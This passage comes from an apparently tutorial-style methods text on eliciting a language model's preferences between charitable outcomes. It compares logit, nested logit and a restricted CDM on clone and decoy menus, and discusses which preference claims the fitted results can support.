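The standard errors of the shifts are 0.12 to 0.13 nats, so the clone and the decoy clearly have an effect. The napkins may have none, but the result is also compatible with a shift of up to about 0.27 nats towards trees.

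She then repeats the calls on another day to measure noise. Suppose the log-odds differ between the two runs by 0.09 nats for the pair and by 0.12 for the menu with the decoy. She subtracts half the sum of these squared differences from the squared shift, as in the study of Jev, which reduces the estimated shift only from 0.49 to 0.47. One set gives a poor estimate of the noise, so in a real study she would average the squared shifts over many sets. She should also vary the wording of the question.

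Next she fits the two richer models to the triples, keeping the utilities from the pairs fixed. Nested logit, with all the tree outcomes in one nest, matches the clone menu when λ = 0.24. The full CDM has separate parameters for every pair of outcomes, so it can't predict anything about outcomes that weren't in the data used to fit it. She therefore uses a restricted version in which the effects depend only on how two options are related. A clone lowers the option it copies by 0.53 nats, a decoy raises its target by 0.49 nats, and an unrelated outcome has no effect.

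The comparison uses a new set of outcomes. It pairs "A school gets 20 new computers" with "A village gets a new well" and adds a clone of the well, a decoy for the well and an unrelated outcome. The model picks the computers over the well 70% of the time. She fits utilities to the new pairs but leaves λ and the CDM's effects unchanged. The shares below are in the order computers, well, clone.

| Held-out menu | Observed | Logit | Nested logit | Restricted CDM |
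|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the clone | 65, 18, 17% | 54, 23, 23% | 66, 17, 17% | 66, 17, 17% |
| With the decoy | 61, 39% | 70, 30% | 70, 30% | 59, 41% |
| With the unrelated outcome | 69, 31% | 70, 30% | 70, 30% | 70, 30% |
| Log-likelihood, 1,800 answers | – | −1,333.2 | −1,318.2 | −1,307.7 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero is better, and predicting the observed shares exactly would score −1,306.7. Nested logit scores 15 nats higher than plain logit, all from the clone menu. The CDM gains the same 15 nats on the clone menu and another 10.5 on the decoy menu. A mixture of orderings could also fit the clone menu, but with fixed weights it would fail on the decoy menu for the same reason as nested logit.

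She would need dozens of sets to trust this ranking. The 1,800 answers concern one pair of causes, so the uncertainty depends mainly on how much the gap between the models varies from set to set.

### Which claims the results would support

A claim about the order of the options requires the least evidence. The model chose the computers more often than the well on every menu, so she could say that it prefers the computers on menus of these kinds. The books lost their lead when the decoy was added. With 600 answers, 48% against 52% is too close to call a reversal, but she would now have to specify the menu to say that the model prefers books.

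To claim a strength of preference, such as a lead of 0.41 nats for books, she would need plain logit to predict the new menus about as well as the richer models do, with shifts small enough for her purpose. If nested logit had done as well as the CDM, she could have kept one utility per outcome, but she would have had to report λ and the nests too. Because the CDM did better, she has to name the menu whenever she reports a strength. A change of scale alone would be less serious, because multiplying by a single factor would correct all the strengths.

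An exchange rate wouldn't need that correction, but the decoy would still change it. Suppose further pairs show that doubling the number of trees adds 0.5 nats to their utility. The model would then be indifferent between 1,000 books and about 88 trees when those are the only options. Adding the 40-tree decoy to the menu would lower that to about 45 trees. To report a single exchange rate, she would have to vary the number of trees on every kind of menu and find roughly the same point of indifference each time.
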